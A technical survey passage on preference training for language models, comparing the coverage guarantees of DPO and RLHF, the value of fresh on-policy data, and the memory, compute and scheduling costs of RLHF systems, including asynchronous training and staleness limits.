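The ratio of two policies' probabilities also measures how well a reward model's training data covers a new policy's responses. Suppose the comparisons use responses from the reference model, and the learned reward has a mean squared error of $\varepsilon$ on those responses. If the new policy never makes a response more than $C$ times as likely as the reference model does, the mean squared error on the new policy's responses is at most $C\varepsilon$. A lower $C$ means better coverage.

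Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, use coverage to separate DPO from RLHF. Global coverage requires a single limit for every possible policy:

$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C_{\mathrm{glo}}\quad\text{for all }\pi,\,x,\,y.$$

Local coverage requires a limit, $C_{\mathrm{loc}}$, only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model, known as a KL ball. Let $J$ now be the true reward minus the KL penalty. Both guarantees assume that the learned reward, implicit or explicit, has a mean squared error of at most $\varepsilon$ on the reference model's responses. Up to constant factors, they are

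$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}})\lesssim C_{\mathrm{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon},\qquad J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_{\mathrm{RLHF}})\lesssim C_{\mathrm{loc}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}.$$

The proofs compare one response from the optimal policy with one from the trained policy. Each response contributes a coverage factor $C$ to the squared error, and taking the square root of $C^2\varepsilon$ gives the form above.

RLHF can rely on local coverage because its objective limits the KL divergence directly. Suppose the reward model's scores always lie between $-R'$ and $R'$. The reference model itself scores at least $-R'$ and pays no penalty. The best policy must do at least as well, and its average score cannot exceed $R'$, so

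$$R'-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\ge -R',\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \mathrm{KL}\le\frac{2R'}{\beta}.$$

Estimating this KL divergence requires samples from the current policy. DPO's loss uses the reference model's probabilities only for responses in the dataset, so it doesn't limit the whole policy in this way. Song and colleagues prove that without global coverage, a DPO policy can fit the reward accurately on the reference model's responses and still have $J=-\infty$.

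Global coverage is unrealistic for text. A policy could always give the reference model's least likely response, so $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ must be at least one divided by the reference model's probability of that response. Ziegler and colleagues' experiments had roughly $10^{113}$ possible 24-token continuations, so the least likely one has a probability of at most about $10^{-113}$, and $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ is at least about $10^{113}$. DPO's guarantee is then too weak to be useful in practice.

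RLHF's guarantee is never weaker than DPO's, but it can be loose. At InstructGPT's $\beta$ of 0.02, scores between −1 and 1 allow a KL divergence of up to 100 nats. Even when the KL divergence is small, the probability ratio on a rare response can be very large, so $C_{\mathrm{loc}}$ can grow exponentially. These are worst-case results, and they don't predict how often DPO fails in practice.

### How DPO can raise an unseen response

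An example with three responses, A, B and C, shows what DPO's loss does not determine. The reference model gives A and B 50% each and never generates C. People compare only A and B and choose A 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1. With $\beta=1$, the optimal policy gives A 73% and B 27%.

If we now multiply both probabilities by $e^{-0.1}$, or about 0.905, A falls to 66% and B to 24%, and we give the remaining 10% to C. The implicit rewards of A and B both fall by 0.1, so the gap between them is still 1 and DPO's loss is the same. But the KL divergence from the reference model is now infinite, because the policy can generate a response that the reference model never generates. Song and colleagues base their proof on this construction. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that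 scaling the probabilities of all the compared responses by a common factor doesn't change the loss, and that the freed probability can go to any other responses.

RLHF multiplies the reference model's probabilities, so it would leave C at zero. But real language models rarely give any response a probability of exactly zero. If the reference model gave C one chance in a billion, the reward model would have to score C about 18 points higher than A for C to reach the same odds against A at $\beta=1$. The gap would only have to be 1.8 points at $\beta=0.1$, and 0.36 at $\beta=0.02$. The protection therefore depends on a large enough $\beta$ and a reward model that doesn't badly overrate C.

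The first example shows that DPO's loss permits a rise in C, but not why training would cause one. Generalisation can cause it. In an example adapted from Song and colleagues, the responses are short, medium and long, and the reference model gives each a third of the probability. People compare only short and medium, and choose medium 73% of the time. Suppose the policy can change log-probabilities only in proportion to length.

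With $\beta=1$, DPO makes medium $e$ times as likely as short. The same slope makes long $e$ times as likely as medium, so the final probabilities are 9%, 24% and 67%. Long, which nobody compared, is now twice as likely as before, while medium, the preferred response, is less likely. This is good if people like the long response best and bad if they dislike it.

Fresh samples wouldn't correct this mistake. A reward model restricted to the same straight line would learn the same slope from the comparisons, and RLHF would reach the same policy. Correcting the mistake would take new judgments of the long response.

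Song and colleagues simulated both situations. In one simulation, 100 responses shared 16 features, and 10,000 comparisons covered only the first 50 responses. DPO and reinforcement learning with a reward model both made the preferred responses less likely and the best response, which was not in the data, more likely. In another simulation, 500 responses had unrelated rewards, and the comparisons covered half of them. DPO raised the average probability of the unseen half, although the data contained no information about its quality.

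Language models show both patterns. Tajwar and colleagues trained Pythia-1.4B with DPO on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark for preference training, and both the preferred and rejected responses became less likely. When they trained the larger Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, the preferred responses became more likely and the rejected ones became less likely. They suggest that a large enough model can move the two probabilities in opposite directions when the paired responses differ more clearly, as they do in UltraFeedback, where they came from models of different ability.

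### Fresh responses without scores

If DPO's weakness is an uncontrolled KL divergence, fresh responses should help even when nobody scores them. Song and colleagues tested this with hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), which applies DPO's loss to the stored comparisons and adds a KL penalty estimated from the current policy's new responses. It needs no reward model or critic.

On summaries of Reddit posts, HyPO raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 42.2% to 46.4% with Pythia-1.4B and from 44.4% to 50.5% with Pythia-2.8B. The KL divergence from the reference model fell from 44.9 to 27.1 for the smaller model and from 69.0 to 49.0 for the larger one. The smaller model's win rates varied by about 2.5 points between runs, so its reduction in KL divergence is better established than its gain in quality. In a chat experiment with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the length-corrected win rate on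 AlpacaEval was 28.4% for DPO and 30.7% for HyPO.

HyPO still did worse on the summaries than published results for PPO. Song and colleagues think their theory may therefore not explain all of RLHF's advantage, and suggest that the learned reward may generalise better. This fits the tests by Lin, Swamy and Razin and their colleagues, in which explicit reward models usually judged unfamiliar wording more accurately than implicit ones.

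### Coverage that improves during training

In the theorems for DPO and RLHF, the comparisons come from one fixed distribution. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyses what happens when the policy being trained generates the responses for new comparisons. In each round, the current policy generates pairs of responses, a judge labels them, and DPO fits a new policy to the labels. A better policy generates responses more like those of the target policy, so the next batch gives more information about the target, and the policy improves again.

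Let $\epsilon$ be the permitted distance between the learned parameters and the target's, $R$ the largest distance at which training might start, and $C$ the worst coverage within that distance. Ignoring constants and some logarithmic factors, the number of labelled pairs needed is

$$n_{\mathrm{offline}}\gtrsim\frac{C}{\epsilon^2},\qquad n_{\mathrm{on\text{-}policy}}\approx\max\left(\frac{R^2}{\epsilon^2},\;C\ln\frac{R}{\epsilon}\right).$$

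The offline figure is a worst-case lower limit for any method that uses only comparisons of the starting policy's responses. On-policy training replaces $1/\epsilon^2$ with a logarithm only in the term that contains coverage. The other term still grows with $1/\epsilon^2$, but poor coverage doesn't increase it.

With $R=10$, $C=1{,}000{,}000$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, the formulas give 100 million pairs offline and 4.6 million on-policy. With $\epsilon=0.001$, they give a trillion offline and 100 million on-policy, and the on-policy figure comes entirely from the $R^2/\epsilon^2$ term. Both methods need at least about $C$ pairs to start learning, because the first useful responses have to come from the starting policy, and if that policy almost never generates a good response, finding one takes many samples.

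The result depends on several assumptions:

- The policies are linear softmax policies, which adjust the starting policy's log-probabilities by a weighted sum of fixed features. The target must belong to this class.
- The judge is exact, with labels that follow the true Bradley–Terry probabilities.
- Each batch contains at least roughly $C$ pairs, and the true rewards are bounded.
- The target policy's responses vary in every direction of the feature space, and coverage changes with distance in a fairly regular way.

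The theorem's assumption of an exact judge matters most for RLHF. An exact judge provides new, correct information about preferences in each round, whereas a fixed reward model repeats its errors. If the judge is inexact, the policy converges to that judge's preferences. The theorem therefore supports using fresh responses with fresh, accurate labels, which is more than ordinary RLHF provides.

Kim and colleagues also tested the idea on language models, with reward models as judges. For summaries, they compared five rounds of on-policy DPO on Pythia-1.4B with five passes over the pairs from the first round. The on-policy model kept improving across the rounds, while the off-policy model levelled off early and got worse after the first pass. The on-policy run used up to five times as many different labelled pairs, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of fresh responses from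 that of more data.

The chat experiments started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had a length-corrected win rate of 32.0% on AlpacaEval. On-policy DPO raised it to 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4% over three rounds. Three off-policy passes reached 41.3%, which beat the first on-policy round but not the second.

Fresh responses did not guarantee steady improvement. REBEL, which trains the policy to match differences in reward between two responses, peaked at 43.8% in its third round and fell to 42.9% by its fifth. Kim and colleagues had predicted a decline because REBEL measures the KL penalty from the previous round's policy instead of the original reference model. Repeated rounds therefore multiply the effect of the reward, pushing the policy towards the single highest-scoring response. Their modified version did best in the fifth round, at 44.1%.

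### Is coverage the whole explanation?

An earlier experiment at Google DeepMind tried to separate coverage from the order in which the policy sees its data. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, used policies with 770 million parameters and four public datasets covering summaries, chat, helpfulness and harmlessness. They used an 11-billion-parameter preference model, which compares two responses at a time, instead of people to label the comparisons for both the online and offline methods and to evaluate the final policies.

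Both methods used the IPO loss, a relative of DPO's. Offline training applied it directly to the labelled comparisons. Online training first fitted a 770-million-parameter preference model to those comparisons, then used that model to label pairs of responses from the current policy. At the same KL divergence from the starting policy, online training generally did better, and its best result was higher on all four datasets. The offline method had the advantage of a wider search over training settings.

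They then saved every pair from an online run and trained a new policy on them offline. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduced the online result. Shuffling the pairs kept the same prompts, responses and labels, and hence the same coverage, but training on them was then little better than ordinary offline training, except on the chat dataset, where it came close to the online result.

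Better responses did not close the gap either. Tang and colleagues used the final online policy, which had a high win rate, to generate both responses in each pair. Training the starting policy offline on these pairs improved it only slightly. Datasets worked better when at least one response in each pair came from the starting policy. The current policy may be so unlikely to produce an excellent response that comparing it with another excellent response does little to improve what the policy generates.

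These results suggest that coverage is not a complete explanation, at least for IPO. When Tang and colleagues switched to a loss that imitates the better response in each pair, the shuffled data performed about as well as online training. Using larger policies, up to 11 billion parameters, also narrowed the gap between shuffled and online data on two of three tasks. The gap between ordinary offline and online training narrowed more slowly as policy size increased.

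Online policies generated better responses than offline policies despite being worse at judging pairs, so judging accuracy did not explain the gap. When Tang and colleagues used each policy's implicit reward to judge the stored pairs, offline policies ranked 60% to 70% correctly and online policies ranked fewer than 50% correctly. Online training keeps changing the pairs it learns from, so it makes better responses more likely without making the policy a good judge of any fixed dataset.

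In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024), a third group, Xu and colleagues, also found that PPO outperformed offline DPO. According to Song and colleagues, they attributed this to PPO's ability to rule out undesirable policies that DPO's loss allows. Xu and colleagues constructed a case in which DPO chooses a response that RLHF would never generate, but they let DPO's learned reward be arbitrarily wrong and assumed that people always choose the better response. The three-response proof needs neither assumption. Xu and colleagues also improved PPO's implementation, so their comparison depends partly on how well each algorithm was tuned.

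### When older or mixed responses are enough

The value of fresh responses depends on where the best responses lie. Tajwar and colleagues tested this with artificial rewards based on length. They used 64 responses for each update but varied how many the policy generated at once, from 64 to 256. With larger batches, more responses were out of date by the time training used them.

When the reward favoured the shortest possible responses, which the reference model rarely generated, fresher samples gave better and faster results. The differences in speed were larger when the preference data also had a very different length distribution from the reference model's responses. But when the reward favoured the average length in the data, about 203 tokens, freshness made almost no difference, because the policy already generated plenty of good responses and didn't need to change much.

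The model can also train on each response more than once. In the shortest-response task, PPO performed about as well with eight updates per response as with one. On-policy best-of-$n$, which trains the policy to imitate its highest-scoring samples, improved with two updates per response and got worse with many more. Tajwar and colleagues attribute the difference to PPO's handling of importance ratios, which stops very off-policy responses from influencing the gradient. Tang and colleagues found a similar tolerance for older data. Shuffling the online data slightly had little effect, but heavier shuffling hurt performance.

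*CROCO* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026) separates two benefits that earlier comparisons often combined. EuroLLM-9B and a 3-billion-parameter Aya model each generated 64 responses to every prompt in each of seven languages. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, the reward model that Rufus-Air also used, scored the responses. Each training pair combined the highest-scoring response with one that scored about two standard deviations below the average. Training consisted of one pass of DPO on these pairs.

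All the pairs existed before training began, so this was offline training on responses from the starting policy. The trained EuroLLM-9B beat the original in all seven languages, with length-corrected win rates of 53.8% to 58.4% according to one AI judge. A second judge found smaller gains for EuroLLM-9B and rated the trained Aya model slightly below the original in Danish and English. Zhang and colleagues found that using responses from other models reduced the benefit, but generating new responses during training did not improve on the offline version.

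So using the model's own responses mattered, but refreshing them made no useful difference. A likely reason is that a single pass of DPO with a small learning rate changes the policy only slightly, so its initial responses remain fairly typical of it. The first batch did stop being useful in the five-round summarisation experiment by Kim and colleagues, which trained for much longer.

Training on off-policy data can also give slightly better results on some measures. In the chat experiment, off-policy DPO scored 57.2% on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, while the final policy from on-policy training scored 55.5%. On ARC, a set of science questions, the scores were 65.6% and 64.5%. These benchmarks are used to check whether training has preserved general abilities, while the on-policy method did better on the quality of its chat responses.

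In theory, mixing the two kinds of data may work better than using either alone. Kim and colleagues designed a sampler that takes half its responses from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution chosen to represent every direction in the feature space. Under their linear model, DPO then needs only two rounds, and the number of samples no longer depends on the starting policy's coverage. Judges still have to label new pairs in the second round, and constructing the fixed distribution requires solving an optimisation problem for every prompt.

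## What does the method cost in memory, computation and time?

On-policy training runs several large models, and the hardware has to hold them all. PPO uses four, which need different amounts of memory. The reference and reward models only produce outputs, so they need memory only for their parameters. The policy and critic also need memory for gradients and optimiser states, as Sheng, Wu and colleagues explain in *HybridFlow* (2024), which describes a system for running RLHF on many graphics processors (GPUs).

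### Memory for four models

In a common setup, a frozen parameter is a 16-bit number, which takes 2 bytes. A parameter being trained takes 16 bytes: 2 for the 16-bit number, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy that can register very small updates, and 8 for the two running averages kept by Adam, the usual optimiser.

A model with 7 billion parameters takes 14 GB of memory if it is frozen and 112 GB if it is trained. In PPO, the policy and critic take 224 GB together, and the reference and reward models take 28 GB. The total is 252 GB, more than three 80 GB GPUs can hold. DPO trains only the policy and keeps a frozen reference model, so it needs 126 GB. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several responses to the same prompt instead of using a critic, needs 140 GB with a reference model and a learned reward model.

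These totals change a lot when the models differ in size. InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model would take 12 GB, while the 175-billion-parameter policy would need 2,800 GB. Sheng and colleagues mention the reverse arrangement, in which a 7-billion-parameter policy learns from a reward model and critic with 70 billion parameters each. The critic alone would need 1,120 GB, ten times as much as the policy.

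Training also has to store activations, the intermediate results that the backward pass uses to compute gradients. Santacroce, Lu and colleagues (2023) estimated in *Efficient RLHF* that full PPO training of Meta's open model Llama 7B would take about 220 GB on each GPU. Activations took up 101 GB of that, even with one example at a time. They estimated that PPO needs over three times as much memory in total as supervised fine-tuning. The ratio is 2.25 for just the parameters, gradients and optimiser records above.

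Generating text also takes memory, because the language model stores intermediate results for every earlier token in a key-value cache. This saves it from reprocessing the whole text for each new token. In a model with 32 layers and internal representations 4,096 numbers wide, a typical shape for 7 billion parameters, the cache takes about half a megabyte per token. Sixty-four responses of 1,000 tokens each would take 34 GB.

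### Computation for each token

A forward pass through a model with $N$ parameters takes about $2N$ operations per token, because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass takes about $4N$ more, so training on a token takes $6N$. If PPO's four models are the same size, each response token costs

$$\underbrace{2N}_{\text{generation}}+\underbrace{3\times 2N}_{\text{reward model, reference model, critic}}+\underbrace{2\times 6N}_{\text{training policy and critic}}=20N.$$

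DPO generates no samples during training, so it needs only $6N$ to train the policy and $2N$ to run the reference model, or $8N$ in total.

| Method | Trained models | Frozen models | Memory at 7 billion parameters | Operations per response token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Policy | None | 112 GB | $6N$ |
| DPO | Policy | Reference | 126 GB | $8N$ |
| GRPO with a reward model | Policy | Reference, reward | 140 GB | $12N$ |
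| PPO | Policy, critic | Reference, reward | 252 GB | $20N$ |

The count leaves out prompts and the extra computation that attention requires for long texts. It also covers only one training pass over each response, and each further PPO pass adds $12N$. Some systems run the policy once more before training to recalculate the probabilities of the tokens it generated, which brings PPO's total to $22N$. *WeChat-YATT* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes this step for a training library at Tencent.

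For a 7-billion-parameter model, $20N$ is 140 billion operations per token. A run with 256,000 responses, as many as InstructGPT's, would take about $1.4\times10^{19}$ operations if each response had 400 tokens. Pre-training the same model on a trillion tokens would take about 3,000 times as many. Newer reinforcement learning runs are much longer. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, used 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of its pre-training compute.

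Human labels are a separate expense, and DPO needs them as much as PPO does. At one minute per response, labelers would have needed 2,200 to 5,000 hours to produce InstructGPT's rankings.

### Why generation takes most of the time

Generation accounts for only a tenth of PPO's operations, but Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *RLHFSpec* that it takes more than 68.4% of total RLHF time. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Long-Tail Generation in Synchronous RLHF Training via Adaptive Tensor Parallelism*, measured between 64% and 82% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on eight GPUs, and the share rose with the maximum response length. Generation's share was lower in Sheng and colleagues' system, where generation and policy training combined took 58.9% of the time.

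Generating a response takes more time per operation than training on it. When the policy trains on a finished response, all the tokens are already known, so the GPU can process them in parallel. During generation, each token depends on the tokens before it, so the GPU has to read all the model's parameters from memory at every step, and each step adds only one token to each response in progress.

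An Nvidia A100 GPU can read roughly 2 terabytes per second and perform roughly 300 trillion operations per second. At those rates, reading 14 GB of parameters takes 7 milliseconds, while the 14 billion operations needed for one token take less than 0.05 milliseconds. The arithmetic units are therefore idle more than 99% of the time, so engineers describe this stage, known as decoding, as limited by memory bandwidth.

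Decoding can be fairly efficient as long as the batch stays large, because all the responses in a batch share each read of the parameters. With the model split across two GPUs, Zhao and colleagues measured 15.4 milliseconds per decoding step for a single response. With 128 responses in progress across the server's GPUs, a step took 24.4 milliseconds.

But the batch shrinks as responses finish. In a collection of one million real conversations with language models, Wang and colleagues found a median response length of 378 tokens and a 95th percentile of 1,373. Response lengths vary much more when models reason. When Zhao and colleagues had the Llama model solve mathematics problems, 2.18% of its responses ran past 16,000 tokens. At that rate, 94% of batches of 128 responses would contain at least one that long.

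The whole batch has to wait for its longest response. At 15.4 milliseconds per token, a 16,000-token response takes just over four minutes, and idle GPUs cannot speed it up because its tokens must be generated in order. Across the maximum lengths that Zhao and colleagues tested, only one response remained unfinished for 46% to 82% of generation time. Average throughput per GPU fell from 13.71 trillion operations per second early in a batch to 0.11 trillion near the end.

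Generation time therefore depends heavily on the longest response, while training time depends on the total number of tokens, so the operation count doesn't reliably predict how long a run takes. Much of the recent work measures the generation bottleneck on mathematics problems. It should be milder for ordinary chat, where the longest responses are shorter.

### Adapters

Training far fewer parameters saves memory. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original model and adds small trainable matrices, called adapters, to its layers. If a layer has a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, LoRA can represent the change to it as the product of a 4,096-by-16 matrix and a 16-by-4,096 matrix, which together have about 131,000 trainable numbers instead of about 16.8 million. The original parameters then need 2 bytes each, and only the adapters need gradients and optimiser records.

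Santacroce and colleagues used LoRA to fit PPO for Llama 7B into 68 GB per GPU. The models took up 53 GB, about as much as four frozen copies would need. They then stopped storing the reference model separately, because it is the policy with its adapter switched off. They did the same with the reward model, which is the critic with its adapter switched off. Their full method, Hydra-PPO, uses one base model for all four roles, with one output layer for the next token and another for the reward.

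The models then took 16 GB. Santacroce and colleagues used the freed memory to process four examples at once instead of one, which cut the time per example from 18.75 seconds to 6.47. Total memory use stayed about the same, at 71 GB.

Sharing a base model had mixed effects on quality. For Llama 7B, Hydra-PPO had an average win rate of 55.5% across four datasets, as judged by GPT-4, compared with 50.7% for PPO with ordinary adapters and 48.6% for supervised fine-tuning. With a 1.3-billion-parameter model, PPO with ordinary adapters did better, at 56.6% compared with 52.3% for Hydra-PPO. Using a single adapter for both the policy and the critic saved a little more memory, but the average win rate for Llama 7B fell to 46.5%. Santacroce and colleagues considered full PPO training too resource-intensive to run, so their comparison does not show how much quality is lost by using adapters.

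### Doing without a critic

GRPO removes the critic altogether and replaces its prediction with the average score of several responses to the same prompt. For $G$ responses with scores $r_1,\dots,r_G$, the advantage of response $i$ is

$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

If four responses score 1.2, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, the mean is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.29. Their advantages are 1.37, 0.34, −0.34 and −1.37, so training makes the first two more likely and the last two less likely.

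Removing a critic the same size as the policy saves $8N$ operations per token and, in the 7-billion-parameter example, 112 GB of memory. It does not shorten generation, because the critic doesn't generate anything. Sheng and colleagues note that ReMax, another method without a critic, needs an additional generation pass to reduce the noise in its gradient estimate. ReMax therefore saves memory but spends more time on generation, which is usually the slowest part of the loop.

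Basic GRPO also loses some information because it gives every token in a response the same advantage, while a critic can assign different advantages to different parts. Dividing by the standard deviation causes another problem with learned rewards. Two responses that score 0.81 and 0.79 get advantages of 1 and −1, the same as two that score 3 and −3, even if the smaller difference is only an error in the reward model.

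*FlashREINFORCE* (2026) also drops the group, generating one response per prompt, and uses neither a critic nor a reference model. If an automatic check replaces the reward model, such a method keeps only the policy in memory. This takes 112 GB in the running example, the same as supervised fine-tuning. However, without a reference model, training has no KL penalty, which is riskier with a learned reward model than with an automatic check.

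### Moving and dividing the models

Engineers can also speed up the loop without changing the algorithm. A large model has to be split across several GPUs, and training and generation work best with different splits. In an example from Sheng and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter policy runs on eight GPUs. The policy may be split across all eight for training, but generation can be faster with four copies, each split across two GPUs and handling a quarter of the prompts.

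Changing from one arrangement to the other, known as re-sharding, means moving parameters between GPUs in every round. A 70-billion-parameter policy has 140 GB of them. Sheng and colleagues cite a measurement in which the transfer took up to 36.4% of the time in each round when the two stages ran on separate devices. Their system, HybridFlow, reorganises the parameters on the same GPUs without storing redundant copies. With this change and more flexible placement of the four models, HybridFlow processed 1.53 to 20.57 times as much data per second as earlier systems. The speedup varied with the algorithm, the model size and the system used for comparison, so the top figure is a poor guide to the gain from better re-sharding alone.

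Placing the models on GPUs involves a similar compromise. Models on separate GPUs can run at the same time, but some GPUs wait idle for another stage to finish. In one arrangement described by Sheng and colleagues, the GPUs for the policy and critic were idle a third of the time. Models that share GPUs have to take turns, and sometimes the software must move one out of memory to make room for the next. Wu and colleagues found that swapping a 32-billion-parameter model took between 20 seconds and nearly a minute. One swap is a small part of a round that lasts tens of minutes, but the time adds up when the system discards uninformative prompts and generates more, since each repetition may need another swap.

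Scoring time also depends on the type of reward model. A conventional reward model scores a finished response in one forward pass. A generative reward model generates reasoning before it gives a score, so it has to decode token by token, as the policy does, and its longest outputs can delay the batch.

### Speeding up generation itself

In speculative decoding, a small model drafts the next few tokens and the policy checks them all in a single forward pass. This pass takes nearly the same time as generating one token, because ordinary decoding leaves most of a GPU's arithmetic capacity unused. If each pass yields three tokens and takes 1.5 times as long as an ordinary decoding step, generation becomes twice as fast. The rule that determines which drafted tokens to keep preserves the policy's distribution over responses, so training remains on-policy.

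The best draft length changes during a round. Early on, when many responses are in progress, checking long drafts for all of them uses up the spare capacity. Near the end, when few responses are left, checking long drafts uses little of that capacity and saves more steps. Wang and colleagues compared 6 and 24 draft tokens and found that 6 worked better under heavy load and 24 under light load. Their system, RLHFSpec, therefore adjusts the number during generation.

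RLHFSpec also moves unfinished responses between copies of the policy. In one example, a busy copy had 24 responses in progress and another had one. Moving five responses from the busy copy to the other raised their combined output from 1,556 to 2,180 tokens per second. The other copy produced seven times as many tokens as before, while the busy copy hardly slowed down because it spent most of its time reading parameters.

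Zhao and colleagues split the policy across more GPUs partway through generation. This adds communication, which slows down a large batch, but it speeds up generation when only one response is left because each GPU has fewer parameters to read for the next token. Going from two GPUs to eight cut the time per token from 15.4 to 9.6 milliseconds for a single response but raised it from 24.4 to 30.9 milliseconds for 128 responses. Switching at the right moment shortened generation by up to 34.6% and the full round by up to 27.2%.

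The difference between those two figures illustrates how the time spent on other stages limits the gain from speeding up one. If generation takes 68.4% of a round, doubling its speed shortens the round by about a third. Even instant generation would make the round only 3.2 times faster.

*RLHFless* (Wei, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) reduces costs with serverless computing, in which a cloud provider starts and stops machines on demand, so hardware is rented only while it is in use. The system predicts the length of each response from earlier rounds, groups prompts with similar predictions and releases the GPUs for short responses early. It also avoids processing the same prompt repeatedly when the policy generates several responses to it. That repetition had taken about 22% of GPU time in one GRPO experiment with four responses per prompt.

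RLHFless was up to 1.35 times faster than the best existing system tested and reduced cost, measured in GPU-seconds, by up to 44.8%. The experiments covered PPO and GRPO on mathematics, science and coding tasks, using 16 GPUs and a simulation of a larger cluster. Cost can fall by more than running time because releasing an idle GPU lowers the bill even when the round takes just as long.

### Overlapping generation and training

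All these systems alternate between generating a batch of responses and training the policy on it. Asynchronous training overlaps the two steps, with some GPUs generating responses continuously while others update the policy. If generation takes 60 seconds and training takes 30 on their separate GPUs, a synchronous round lasts 90 seconds, but an asynchronous system can complete one every 60. The drawback is that the responses are stale, because the policy has already changed by the time it trains on them.

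In *Asynchronous RLHF*, Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained each update on responses from one step earlier. To their knowledge, all published RLHF systems at the time were synchronous. A 2.8-billion-parameter model that summarized Reddit posts reached the same quality 25% faster than with synchronous training. LLaMA 3.1 8B trained as a chatbot about 40% faster, with equal quality according to GPT-4, and a 1-billion-parameter model trained about 70% faster on school mathematics problems.

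Part of the gain on summaries came from better software. The asynchronous system generated text with vLLM, a library built for text generation, while the synchronous one used a general training library on all four GPUs. In a separate test with a 7-billion-parameter model, vLLM generated text 12 times faster. A synchronous system that also used vLLM would have been a stronger baseline, though switching between generation and training software on the same GPUs adds overhead.

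To test how much staleness RLHF can tolerate, Noukhovitch and colleagues generated enough responses for $N$ updates at a time, with $N$ ranging from 1 to 64. A 6.7-billion-parameter gold reward model stood in for human judgment, and a smaller learned reward model supplied the training signal. PPO's win rate barely changed between $N=1$ and $N=2$, then fell as $N$ increased. At a given KL divergence from the starting policy, however, the win rate was about the same for every $N$, so stale responses lowered the win rate by slowing the policy's movement away from its starting point.

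The algorithm made a large difference. PPO was best with fresh responses, but online DPO, which has the reward model rank pairs of the policy's new responses, tolerated older ones better. Online DPO was the only method that learned a reasonable amount at $N=64$. Larger policies also tolerated older responses better, but larger reward models did not increase tolerance.

*Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (2025) replaces the usual objective in preference training with one designed for off-policy data. It reports training about five times faster than Noukhovitch and colleagues' asynchronous DPO with the same amount of compute. *LlamaRL* (2025), which describes a system for training large models across many GPUs, likewise concludes that staleness has a negligible effect once the algorithm corrects for it.

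Generation and training can sometimes overlap without stale responses. In *Periodic Asynchrony* (2025), the generating GPUs receive the latest parameters at the start of each round, and training begins on finished responses while the rest are still in progress. Every response is on-policy as long as the generating policy and the policy being trained keep the same parameters until the round ends. The next round still has to wait for the longest response in the current one, so the method recovers only part of the idle time.

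### How much staleness is too much?

Khatri and colleagues ran the largest of these comparisons, in a study that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with automatic checks and fitted a curve to its progress to separate how fast it learned from the level at which it would stop improving. One method generated a large batch and then made several updates from it. The other sent new parameters to the generating GPUs after every update, even in the middle of a response. Their projected final levels were similar, but the second method needed much less compute to get there because the GPUs spent less time idle. The best limit on staleness in their tests was eight updates.

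Li, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, found that higher limits slowed learning over the first 400 updates of another 8-billion-parameter model, with the longest delay at a limit of eight. The two results are compatible because Li and colleagues compared progress at the same number of updates, whereas Khatri and colleagues compared it at the same amount of compute. Stale responses can make each update less useful but still save time overall if the system completes enough additional updates.

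Li and colleagues also separate the staleness that builds up while a response is generated from the staleness that builds up while it waits in a queue. Suppose the policy generates a whole response with version 10 of its parameters. If training has reached version 13 when the response is finished and uses it at version 18, generation adds three updates of staleness and waiting adds five. Waiting has no benefit when the training GPUs already have enough work, so their method, PACE, discards surplus responses. Discarding by age alone could remove too many long answers to hard problems, so PACE also uses how much the policy's probabilities for the text have changed. It matched the accuracy of synchronous training with 47.1% less GPU time.

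High staleness can also make training collapse. In *Stale but Stable*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model with delays of one and eight updates between parameter transfers. With a delay of one, its benchmark score stayed near 0.30. With a delay of eight, the score rose to about 0.34 but then fell to 0.14 by update 449, so an experiment stopped at the peak would have missed the collapse.

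The size of each update matters as much as the number of them. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, varied the learning rate, $\eta$, and the number of updates between parameter transfers, $S$. For Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, the boundary between stable and collapsing runs was roughly where

$$S\eta=\text{constant}.$$

The distance between the old and new policies depends on the number of updates multiplied by their size. So if a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ is just stable with transfers every four updates, transfers every 16 updates would require a learning rate of about $2.5\times10^{-7}$.

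In the runs that collapsed, the number of updates before collapse was roughly inversely proportional to the learning rate $\eta$. Halving the learning rate could make an unstable run last twice as long without making it stable. Song and colleagues recommend testing chosen settings over the full planned length of training. Their experiments used basic GRPO with no special correction for staleness, so the constant applies to that algorithm and setup.

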